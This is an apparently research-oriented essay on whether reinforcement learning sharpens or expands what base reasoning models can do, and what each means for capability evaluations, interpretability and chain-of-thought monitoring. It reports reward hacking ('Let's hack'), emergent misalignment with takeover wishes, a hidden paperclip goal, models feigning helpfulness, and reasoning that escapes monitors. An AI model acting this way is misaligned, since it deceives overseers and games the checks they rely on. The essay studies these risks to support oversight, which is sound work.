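# Sharpening or expansion: what each implies for predicting and overseeing reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

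## What sharpening and expansion mean, and what overseers want to know

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before answering. Developers build them in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This produces the base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to favour correct answers in particular. Reinforcement learning then trains the model towards correct answers by having it attempt tasks and updating the network to make the attempts that scored well more probable.

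Researchers still disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a model. Some think it mostly makes the model more reliable at producing what it already could, which they call sharpening. Others think it can give the model abilities or ways of reasoning that it lacked, which they call expansion. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, laid out evidence for both views without taking a side. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why*, a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, reported a three-dollar experiment under the heading "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The answer matters to the people who have to predict and supervise these models, because much of what they know about a trained model depends on its resemblance to the pretrained model.

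### From base model to reasoning model

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described one such training run in unusual detail. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. The company added no machine-written text on purpose, but some of the web pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had generated, so calling the pretraining data "human text" is a slight simplification.

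The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from this base model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The term RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining. "Verifiable" means that a program can check the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, and for a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

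At each step of the run the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The training algorithm then compared the 16 answers to a question with one another and gave each an "advantage", a number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, its probability moves:

A = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the token choices in the four right answers more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score for correctness, so that score gives the model nothing to learn from on that question. R1-Zero also received a reward for putting its output in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps,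 its average first-try score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero was prompted to write its reasoning before its answer. This written reasoning is called the chain of thought, or CoT, and one instance of it is a trace. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The traces still grew much longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work, reconsidered steps and tried alternative approaches.

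Guo and colleagues gave support to both views of their result. They hoped for expansion when they skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, partly because human examples might prevent "the exploration of superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". But in an appendix they gave an explanation close to a definition of sharpening. They said pretraining had exposed the base model to so much mathematics and code that it could generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out and improved the good ones.

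### What a base model can already produce

Both terms depend on what it means for a base model to be able to produce something. One answer uses the model's support, the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. Taken strictly, the support of a modern language model is almost everything. At each position the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

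probability of token i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets some probability. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the support therefore includes every finite text the generation rules permit, including a correct proof of every provable theorem, if the proof fits in the output. Many sampling procedures give unlikely tokens zero probability by discarding them, but these zeros are little evidence of what the network has learned.

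On this strict reading, no ordinary training run could expand a model, because the model already gives every permitted output a nonzero probability. The reading is also useless for prediction. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular 100-token solution that way is 1 in 10^500 per attempt.

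Sharpening and expansion can be usefully defined in terms of a model's effective support, meaning the outputs likely enough to appear in a number of samples that someone could feasibly draw. Sharpening is training that raises the probability of good outputs the base model already produced at a measurable rate. Expansion is training that yields solutions or ways of reasoning the base model does not produce at any feasible number of samples. The boundary between the two therefore depends on the sampling budget. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes the behavior it classes as unsupported as "unreachable relative to the current base model, budget, and training process".

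"Sharpening" also has an older, narrower meaning, which causes some confusion. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) used the word for training a model towards the responses it already rates most highly, such as those to which it assigns the greatest probability, with no outside checker. RLVR has a checker, which adds information. In experiments with models of about 4 billion parameters, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that training on a task reward consistently beat training on the model's own preferences, which became unstable and eventually collapsed. This result counts against RLVR being sharpening in the narrow sense. It does not settle whether RLVR is sharpening in the sense that matters here, which is that the base model already occasionally produced the solutions the checker rewarded.

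### Measuring reach with pass@k

Researchers usually measure effective support with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem with probability 0.001, its pass@1 is 0.1%, and anyone who tested it once would almost certainly record a failure. Its pass@100 is about 9.5%, and its pass@1000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If reinforcement learning then raises the probability to 0.5, pass@1 rises from 0.1% to 50%. This is sharpening, because a tester who drew a thousand samples from the base model would more likely than not have found the solution before training. If the base model's probability had been one in a trillion, a thousand samples would have had about one chance in a billion of including the solution, and reaching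 the same 50% would be expansion.

The formula also suggests why expansion is hard to achieve. If each sampled answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains a correct one about 1.6% of the time, so a run with many such questions will sometimes have a success to reinforce. With a one-in-a-trillion chance, it practically never will. For a solution that unlikely to become common, training would have to work indirectly, say by strengthening skills on easier problems until the model sometimes produced the hard solution.

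Testers don't know p, so they estimate it from a finite sample. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives figures that are consistently too low. The paper instead draws n samples, with n at least k, counts the c correct ones, and calculates the chance that k samples picked from those n without replacement would all be failures. One minus that chance is an unbiased estimate of the probability that at least one of k samples is correct.

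Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 independent attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success probability is still about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. A claim of expansion based on such a test therefore shows that the solution was rare in the base model, but doesn't establish that it was absent. A more awkward problem for oversight is that checking only final answers does not reveal whether the model reached them by a new kind of reasoning. A trained model could solve exactly the problems its base could solve while writing traces the base would never have written. Yue and colleagues read some of the traces by hand as well as comparing base and trained models at large k, where they found that the base models caught up with the trained ones and overtook them.

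### The inference under test

The hope that sharpening would be good news for oversight rests on a chain of three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model.
2. The trained model's behavior therefore stays within what the base model learned from human text.
3. Capability evaluations, interpretability findings and the reading of written reasoning therefore stay valid for the trained model.

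Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including harmful tasks such as carrying out a cyberattack. If training only sharpens the model, evaluators can forecast the outer limit of what it will do reliably after training by sampling the base model many times and listing every task on which it ever succeeds. If training expands the model's abilities, the list will miss some tasks, and evaluators won't know which ones. The forecast also doesn't cover how often the model will succeed, so the list can include both an attack that works once in a thousand tries and one that works every time, though they pose very different dangers.

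Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to find out which concepts it represents and how it computes its outputs. The work is laborious, so they would like findings about a base model to carry over to every reasoning model trained from it. Sharpening would make that more plausible but would not guarantee it, because sharpening is a claim about outputs, and a trained network can compute the same outputs as its base model in a different way.

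In chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, a monitor, usually another language model, reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated on a task. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model being monitored, and it doesn't require a complete record of the model's computation. In OpenAI's example, a model doing long multiplication doesn't write out 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can supply the step itself doesn't need to see it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two components of monitorability, legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains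 all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output).

Sharpening would give people who monitor a model's CoT a reason to take its words at face value. If a trained model only writes the kinds of traces that its base model learned from people, "let me check this" should mean roughly what it means when a person writes it. Expansion would remove that reason, but it wouldn't prove that the words mean something else, because a model might discover a method no human had used and still explain it in clear English.

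### Why developers came to rely on written reasoning

The argument matters more for CoT monitoring than for the other two tools. The case for CoT monitoring took shape in July 2025, when *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity". The paper's 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) described the opportunity as luck. He recalled that ten years earlier, people in the field expected capable agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, where an overseer could judge them only by what they did. Instead, the field ended up with models that reason in natural language before they act.

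Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect traces to be informative. The first, necessity, is that models have to write out some of their reasoning. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The second reason, propensity, is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to. Necessity is the more reliable reason, because training can change a tendency. But it applies only to harms that require extended reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues left open whether the worst harms do.

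If a model needs its reasoning tokens to do a task, they must carry information it uses, but a person may still be unable to understand them, because a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues argued for readability from a "natural language prior", the strong tendency to use words much as people do that a model acquires from pretraining on human text. This part of their case depends on something like sharpening, because the traces stay readable only as long as later training preserves that tendency. The limit on serial reasoning comes from the architecture, so it holds whatever reinforcement learning does to the model's abilities.

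They also had practical evidence. Models that exploited flaws in a task or obeyed malicious instructions planted in a web page often said so in their traces, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". RLVR typically rewards outcomes, so a model is under little direct pressure to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. By contrast, an ordinary chatbot asked to think step by step is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as in any other reply.

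The same paper listed ways this could fail. Further scaling of reinforcement learning might let traces drift away from legible language, since so little of the training signal would come from human data. Developers might train the traces themselves to be shorter or more presentable, and so make them a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. Training pressure on final answers might also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. New architectures might let models reason at length internally. The paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) turned much of this into recommended norms for the industry. It advised developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability can offer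 similar insight, which it judged interpretability did not yet offer.

Some premises of the 2025 paper have weakened, so it is best read as a starting point. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) break the case for monitoring chains of thought into five conditions. The written reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks; it must be in readable human language; it must reflect the computation the model performs; the monitor must catch harmful behavior; and reading the traces must add something to watching the model's actions alone. Sharpening would help most with readability and has little bearing on necessity. A model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down can get past a monitor even if everything it writes is in plain English. Davies and Bearman report that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026,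 it disclosed a substantial fall in monitorability and a much larger set of tasks that the model can complete with no chain of thought.

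## The argument that a sharpened model behaves like the human text it learned from

A sharpened model might behave in familiar ways because its base model learned to predict human text. To predict the next word of a forum quarrel or a mathematics lecture, a network has to pick up how the people involved think and write. A well-trained base model can therefore continue text in the manner of a very wide range of characters. If reinforcement learning only changes how likely these continuations are, it selects among characters and habits that the model already has. In that case, knowing how people write, and what a person who writes one thing tends to do next, is a good basis for predicting how the trained model will behave.

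### From simulators to personas

Much of the vocabulary for this idea comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay on GPT-3 and similar models by the pseudonymous writer janus. Janus compared a base model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to objects that obey those laws, calling the model the "simulator" and the characters "simulacra". A character can have goals and plans, but the model will continue the villain's speech as readily as the hero's. Janus attributed this to pretraining, which teaches the network to predict existing text and never scores it on the consequences of its own output, so the network isn't rewarded for steering events. Reinforcement learning does score outputs by their results, and janus expected it to produce agents by default. The essay's argument is therefore about base models, and it leaves open whether the simulator picture still applies after reinforcement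 learning.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly, might work like a prompt. A prompt that opens like a physics textbook sets a condition on the model's predictions, and the model predicts how such a document would continue. RLHF could likewise amount to a condition such as "given that people like this answer". Under this "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", the trained model still predicts text, but only from a selected part of what it learned in pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues called the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, though they thought a KL penalty would help it to hold. They worried that training might instead cause the network to choose its own outputs using the machinery with which it predicts goal-directed people. They also worried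 that the condition might be so complicated that the network could more simply encode an agent that works out what earns reward and does it.

The most developed version of the argument came from three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. They hold that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the finished product behaves. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The strictest reading makes training resemble Bayesian updating:

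new odds of a character = old odds × (how likely that character is to write the example / how likely the alternative is to write it)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious programmer hides a security hole in half of the programs they write, while a well-meaning one does so in one program in a thousand. A single training example with a hidden hole multiplies the odds by 500, to about 5 to 1 in favor of malice. If the user had asked for the security hole, both kinds of programmer would supply it, and the odds would hardly change.

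These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the results of some otherwise puzzling experiments. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This broader change did not occur when they trained on the same code with prompts that asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would write such code in each situation. Their explanation came after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

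*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, which gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, and found that the characters' traits could still transfer to the Assistant. A model's internal representations of traits also seem to persist through later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the directions for particular traits in a base model's internal activity can still push the finished assistant towards those traits.

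Marks and colleagues also argue that training should be expected to reuse abilities a network already has. A network that can imitate planners and problem-solvers has a flexible way to pursue goals. Adapting that ability is probably easier than building a new one from nothing, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses.

They don't claim that a trained model only predicts human text. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message, which said that the model would get a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and would have to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. Ordinary text about coin flips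 gives no reason to favor heads. Either the Assistant's preferences had affected words that were supposed to be the user's, or training had changed more than which character the model plays.

RLVR may also fit the persona picture less well than training for a helpful manner does. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that telling a model to answer as, say, a mathematician, a carpenter or a kindergartener changed its mathematics scores less if it had been trained with RLVR than if it had learned from worked examples or from another model's outputs. RLVR may have fixed one competent persona so firmly that a prompt can't change it. Or it may have made the model's problem-solving less dependent on persona, in which case we could learn less about its reasoning from its persona.

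### Human text contains deceit and stories of rogue AI

A model can learn the habits of bad characters as easily as those of good ones. Janus's more general "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers thought it extremely implausible that anything in the later training would have encouraged that goal.

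Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of such writing. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

The best reply to the objection draws on the same result. Developers who can trace bad behavior to the text can change the text, which is why Marks and colleagues favor adding stories about admirable AI. They also expect the remaining dangers to take recognizable forms, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Auditors can use the many human examples of these traits to look for the corresponding activity inside a network. This should help auditors know what to look for, but it gives little reason to expect a model trained on human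 text to be benign by default.

### Training can make a rare behavior common

Some of a base model's behaviors are too rare for ordinary tests to reveal. As *Simulators* points out, a tester can try only one setup at a time out of a vast number. A training run can sample far more answers than a tester would. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million, at 512 per step for 10,400 steps. A behavior that appeared once in a million answers would have turned up about five times in that run, while a tester who drew 10,000 samples would have had about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the behavior earned reward, training could make it routine without teaching the model anything new. Reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, is an obvious candidate.

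However, testers can use more than a behavior's frequency to find it. Training tends to amplify what earns reward, so developers can search their tasks for loopholes before the run starts. They can also test the model after training, when behavior that exploits a loophole should be common enough to see. If they suspect a particular trait, they can use its internal direction to bring it out instead of waiting for it to appear. These methods work best for loopholes and traits that someone has already thought of, and could easily miss a behavior that needs an unusual trigger.

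Personas may also not fully explain reward hacking. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a 2026 interview with Owain Evans, the AI researcher guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behavior in models comes from personas. But he allows that reward hacking might reflect a drive to earn reward that is not fully part of the Assistant's character. If so, knowing that character would be a poor guide to the behavior that training reinforces most strongly.

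### Familiar parts can form an unfamiliar whole

Even if a model learned every habit from human text, it may combine them in ways that the text does not. Janus saw this as one of the most remarkable things about language models. Words combine into endless new meanings, so a model that has learned the rules of combination can describe situations that nobody has described. Janus also cited the Decision Transformer, which learned from recordings of random actions labeled with their scores. When users asked it for high-scoring behavior, it matched the best methods for learning from recorded data, even though none of its recordings showed a skilled player.

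Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user, but an auditor looking for a dishonest character would not find one, because Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know.

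*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post from early 2026, extends the objection. Pretraining text contains no real superintelligence, so a model that reinforcement learning makes superintelligent would have to extrapolate beyond every character in that text. The post argues that RLVR differs so much from the way people learn and mature that the resulting model would not share the values people would reach by growing wiser.

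One commenter answered that a model is unlikely to suddenly start predicting what a superintelligence would do at some threshold, and thought the motives reinforced during training would mostly persist. The commenter worried instead that developers might have rewarded a character who only pretended to be virtuous and would stop once it had enough power. The reply is persuasive about gradual change, but it leaves developers with the difficult task of identifying the character correctly while the model is still weak.

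Written reasoning is the basis for a second reply, because a reader can often follow an original proof one ordinary step at a time. It is harder to know what each step is for, since every step in a plan to mislead an auditor can look like sensible office work. Hubinger and colleagues warned that trusting a chain of reasoning requires knowing what sort of reasoner the model is predicting at each step.

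### Pretraining data now includes text that models wrote

DeepSeek's pretraining data already contained some answers from OpenAI's models, and Hubinger and colleagues expected such material to become more common. In an early example they gave, GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article about the future of AI, then answered "an AI writer" when they prompted it to name the article's author.

Hubinger and colleagues also saw a less obvious way for a model to imitate machines. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Asking a predictor for outstanding work can therefore make it predict an AI author, even if most of its training text came from people. Reinforcement learning that rewards outstanding work might have the same effect. They feared that a model asked for work beyond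 human ability would predict the output of a powerful and hostile AI.

One reply can draw on Marks and colleagues. Text by and about earlier assistants may gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant that later models can start from. Developers know a good deal about those earlier assistants, so the new models need not be mysterious. But developers would increasingly rely on what they know about previous models, and less on what they know about human writers. A flaw in one generation could also pass to the next through the text. The reports on frontier systems, discussed later, include measured effects of model-written data.

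### Whether an inherited character survives harder training

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist challenged the reliance on pretraining more directly in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He described two main ways of training a model to be aligned, meaning that it tries to do the right thing by human standards. One rewards good behavior during reinforcement learning. The other draws on pretraining data, either by adding suitable text or by focusing the model on an "aligned" part of what it has learned, and he named the persona selection model as an example. He thought the second approach doesn't hold up well under further optimization. If developers start with a model that thinks generally aligned thoughts and train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, "bending the 'aligned' seeming thoughts as needed to achieve the goal". He thought recent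 cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model had probably shown this happening.

People also engage in motivated reasoning, so a defender of the persona view could say that the model learned this habit from human text. That would support the claim about where the behavior came from, but it would not help a developer who had counted on the model to behave like the good character.

An OpenAI experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), tested a related question six months earlier. The team made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included RLVR on mathematics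 and code but no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions still ranked in the expected order. On most tests of realistic conversation, good and bad stories led to similar results, and on tests of the model acting as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. The stories therefore had little influence beyond situations like those they described. Alignment scores improved as the training went on in every conversational test except one about blackmail, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning destroyed a good character. The experiment also used a small amount of one kind of text, and its training tasks may have been much milder than the very hard objectives that worried Pachocki.

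Marks and colleagues had already said that much larger training runs might make models less persona-like, although they had not noticed their account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a forum post from April 2026, suggests that weak reinforcement learning may select personas while strong reinforcement learning goes beyond them. The post leaves open where the change happens and how to measure it.

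*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from late 2024, argued that models trained to imitate people were relatively safe and that reinforcement learning on hard problems would end that safety. According to the post, such training would reward planning and deception, and it would reward whatever tokens led to a good result, even if they misrepresented the model's thinking. One commenter disagreed, arguing that chain-of-thought reasoning had made alignment easier because it moved more of the computation into words that people can read.

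The commenter was comparing two ways to reach the same level of ability. One uses a weaker text generator that reinforcement learning has taught to reason in writing, and the other uses a stronger one that does more of its thinking internally. The commenter preferred the first, but agreed that applying reinforcement learning to any given model probably makes it riskier. The two sides therefore disagreed less than they first seemed to. Both would probably prefer a model that reasons in words to one like the game-playing systems that learned Go entirely by reinforcement learning, without human examples. The commenter's argument also assumes that the model needs its written reasoning, which is less true of recent models.

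Even the persona selection model makes no firm prediction about whether written reasoning will stay readable. Marks and colleagues say it should stay readable if the network treats the reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts. If the network instead treats it as scratch work that helps produce the Assistant's lines, no human character is speaking, and there is less reason to expect the text to sound human.

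### Inherited, predictable and safe

People who discuss sharpening often conflate three properties. A behavior is inherited if it comes from pretraining, predictable if overseers can say in advance when it will occur, and safe if it does no serious harm. Claude Opus 4's paperclip goal was clearly inherited, and a reader of AI fiction might have guessed it, but a capable model that acted on it could do serious harm.

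A model can also inherit a behavior that overseers can't predict. Hubinger and colleagues point out that rewarding helpfulness might select "a very helpful AI" or "an AI pretending to be helpful". Both characters appear in human writing and both would earn the same reward, so developers could not tell from the training results which one they had.

Safe and predictable behavior need not come from the human text a model learned from. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that introduced instructions for making anthrax and had no user or assistant in it. The model always changed the subject. They counted this as evidence against the view that a trained model only predicts text, since one would expect a pure predictor to continue with the instructions.

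*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* also treats whether motives are human-like and whether they are safe as separate questions, but concedes that stranger motives make it harder to ensure that a model behaves well in new situations. Inheritance from human text is therefore useful to overseers mainly because it helps them predict what a model will do. If RLVR only sharpens, they can start from what they know about people, but they still have to find out which inherited behaviors the training selected and whether those are the ones they want.

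## What a KL penalty guarantees under sharpening and under expansion

Developers who want a trained model to keep the habits it learned from human text usually add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the model's outputs become less like those of a fixed reference model. The reference is normally a copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning. The mathematics of the penalty is simple, so we can work out what it would guarantee if training worked perfectly, and then ask how far real training falls short.

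### The objective and its solution

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let policy(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an output y, and ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. Then

KL(policy, ref) = sum over all y of policy(y) × log(policy(y) / ref(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference answers a question "yes" half the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. The divergence between identical models is 0. The order of the two models matters because the sum weights each output by how often the trained model writes it. The divergence therefore rises sharply when the trained model writes things the reference would almost never write, but only slightly when it stops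 writing things the reference often writes.

Training with a KL penalty maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy, ref)

where the coefficient β sets the price of each nat. To find the best possible policy, we can treat the probability of each output as a free variable, require the probabilities to add up to 1, and set the derivative to zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short version of the calculation. For every output y,

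r(y) − β × (log(policy(y) / ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where r(y) is the reward and λ is a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for the policy gives

best policy(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference model with each output's probability scaled up according to its reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. They also showed that maximizing the penalized objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to this posterior, so training amounts to approximating a Bayesian update as well as the network can. Without the penalty, the objective does not reward variety, and a model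 could get a perfect score by always producing the same top-scoring output.

This gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning works like a prompt, since at the optimum it conditions the model's predictions. Real training may not reach the optimum, and Korbak and colleagues conceded that their account did not explain how reward and divergence grew together in actual runs.

### What the optimum does with a right-or-wrong reward

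With RLVR's reward of 1 or 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β) before normalizing and leaves the wrong ones alone. For the model's overall success rate on a problem, this means

new odds of success = old odds × exp(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand tries, its odds of success are 1 to 999, and after training they are about 22 to 1, a success rate of about 96%. If the reference solves the problem once in a million tries, the success rate can rise only to about 2% under the same penalty.

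| Success rate of the reference | Optimum with β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.27% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.00027% | 2.2% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| One in a trillion | about 3 in a trillion | about 2 in 100 million | 0.05% | over 99.9% |

At moderate settings, the penalty therefore separates sharpening from expansion fairly well. With a β of 0.1, no single output can become more than 22,000 times as likely as it was before training. Training can then make a behavior reliable if it would probably have appeared in a thousand samples from the original model, but a behavior that would probably not have appeared in a billion samples stays rare.

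The optimum also preserves the mix of correct answers. It multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so if the reference writes one correct solution twice as often as another, the trained model will too. This is good news for overseers, because if 99% of the reference's correct traces are in readable English, 99% of the trained model's correct traces will be as well.

But "correct" here means whatever the checker accepts. Suppose the reference model passes the check once in 1,000 attempts, and one in 100 of those passes exploits a flaw in the test. The reference model then cheats once in 100,000 attempts. At the optimum with β = 0.1, exploits still make up one in 100 passes, but the model passes 96% of the time. It therefore cheats in about one in 100 attempts, nearly 1,000 times as often as the reference model, despite the penalty.

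An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, since no multiplier can change it. This rules out almost no expansion, because no permitted output starts at exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the model can't collapse onto a few outputs, because if the reference gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. That is strictly true, but the optimum could still give an output a probability of one in a trillion, which is too low for anyone to ever see it.

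The choice of β matters more than either of these facts about zero. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's coefficient was 0.001, which gives a multiplier in the formula of exp(1000), or roughly 10^434. The formula only roughly fits DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of answers and estimates the penalty token by token. Still, with a coefficient that small, the penalty does little to stop the model from learning a rare solution, and the main obstacle is that the model has to produce one during training.

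### How a small charge per token becomes a large budget

A reasoning model's trace can run to thousands of tokens. The divergence for a whole trace is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the traces the trained model writes. Even a small average divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens.

Suppose the reference shows some behavior in one trace in a million. The cheapest way to make it appear with probability p is to raise all the traces that contain it by the same factor, which costs

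p × log(p / 0.000001) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / 0.999999)

At p = 0.76 this is just under 10 nats. A model that has drifted by only 0.001 nats per token could therefore show a one-in-a-million behavior about 76% of the time, or a one-in-a-trillion behavior about 39% of the time.

These figures are much higher than the 2% in the table because a cap on divergence works differently from a penalty on it. With β at 0.1, a divergence of 10 nats adds a penalty of 1.0 but raises reward by at most 0.76, so the optimal policy wouldn't diverge that far. A developer who caps the divergence, or just monitors it and is reassured by a low number, doesn't have this protection.

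Small models drift further than this in ordinary training. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the starting model. On average, the two models' distributions overlapped by 95.7% at each token. By Pinsker's inequality, that overlap implies a divergence of at least about 0.0037 nats per token, or 37 nats over 10,000 tokens. In principle, that is enough for the trained model to routinely write something the starting model would write once in 10^16 traces. Most of the drift was probably harmless changes in wording and layout, but we can't confirm that from the total divergence.

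### A model of people is not the people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raised a more basic problem. Developers would like the trained model to stay close to people they trust, but they can only penalize its distance from a model that imitates people. Suppose a person would never take some action, but a model trained to imitate that person can't rule the action out and gives it a tiny probability. A policy that copies the imitator exactly then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

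According to their main theorem, this gap is easiest to exploit in new situations. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen and gives more weight to those that take less code to write. One explanation is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, and from then on do whatever maximizes a certain reward. Past data can't count against this explanation because the event has not occurred, so the imitator must keep giving it some weight. How much depends on the extra code needed to describe the event and the switch. If that took 20 extra bits, the weight would be at least about one in a million of that given to the normal explanation. A policy could then adopt the reward-maximizing behavior with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats, however long it kept the behavior up.

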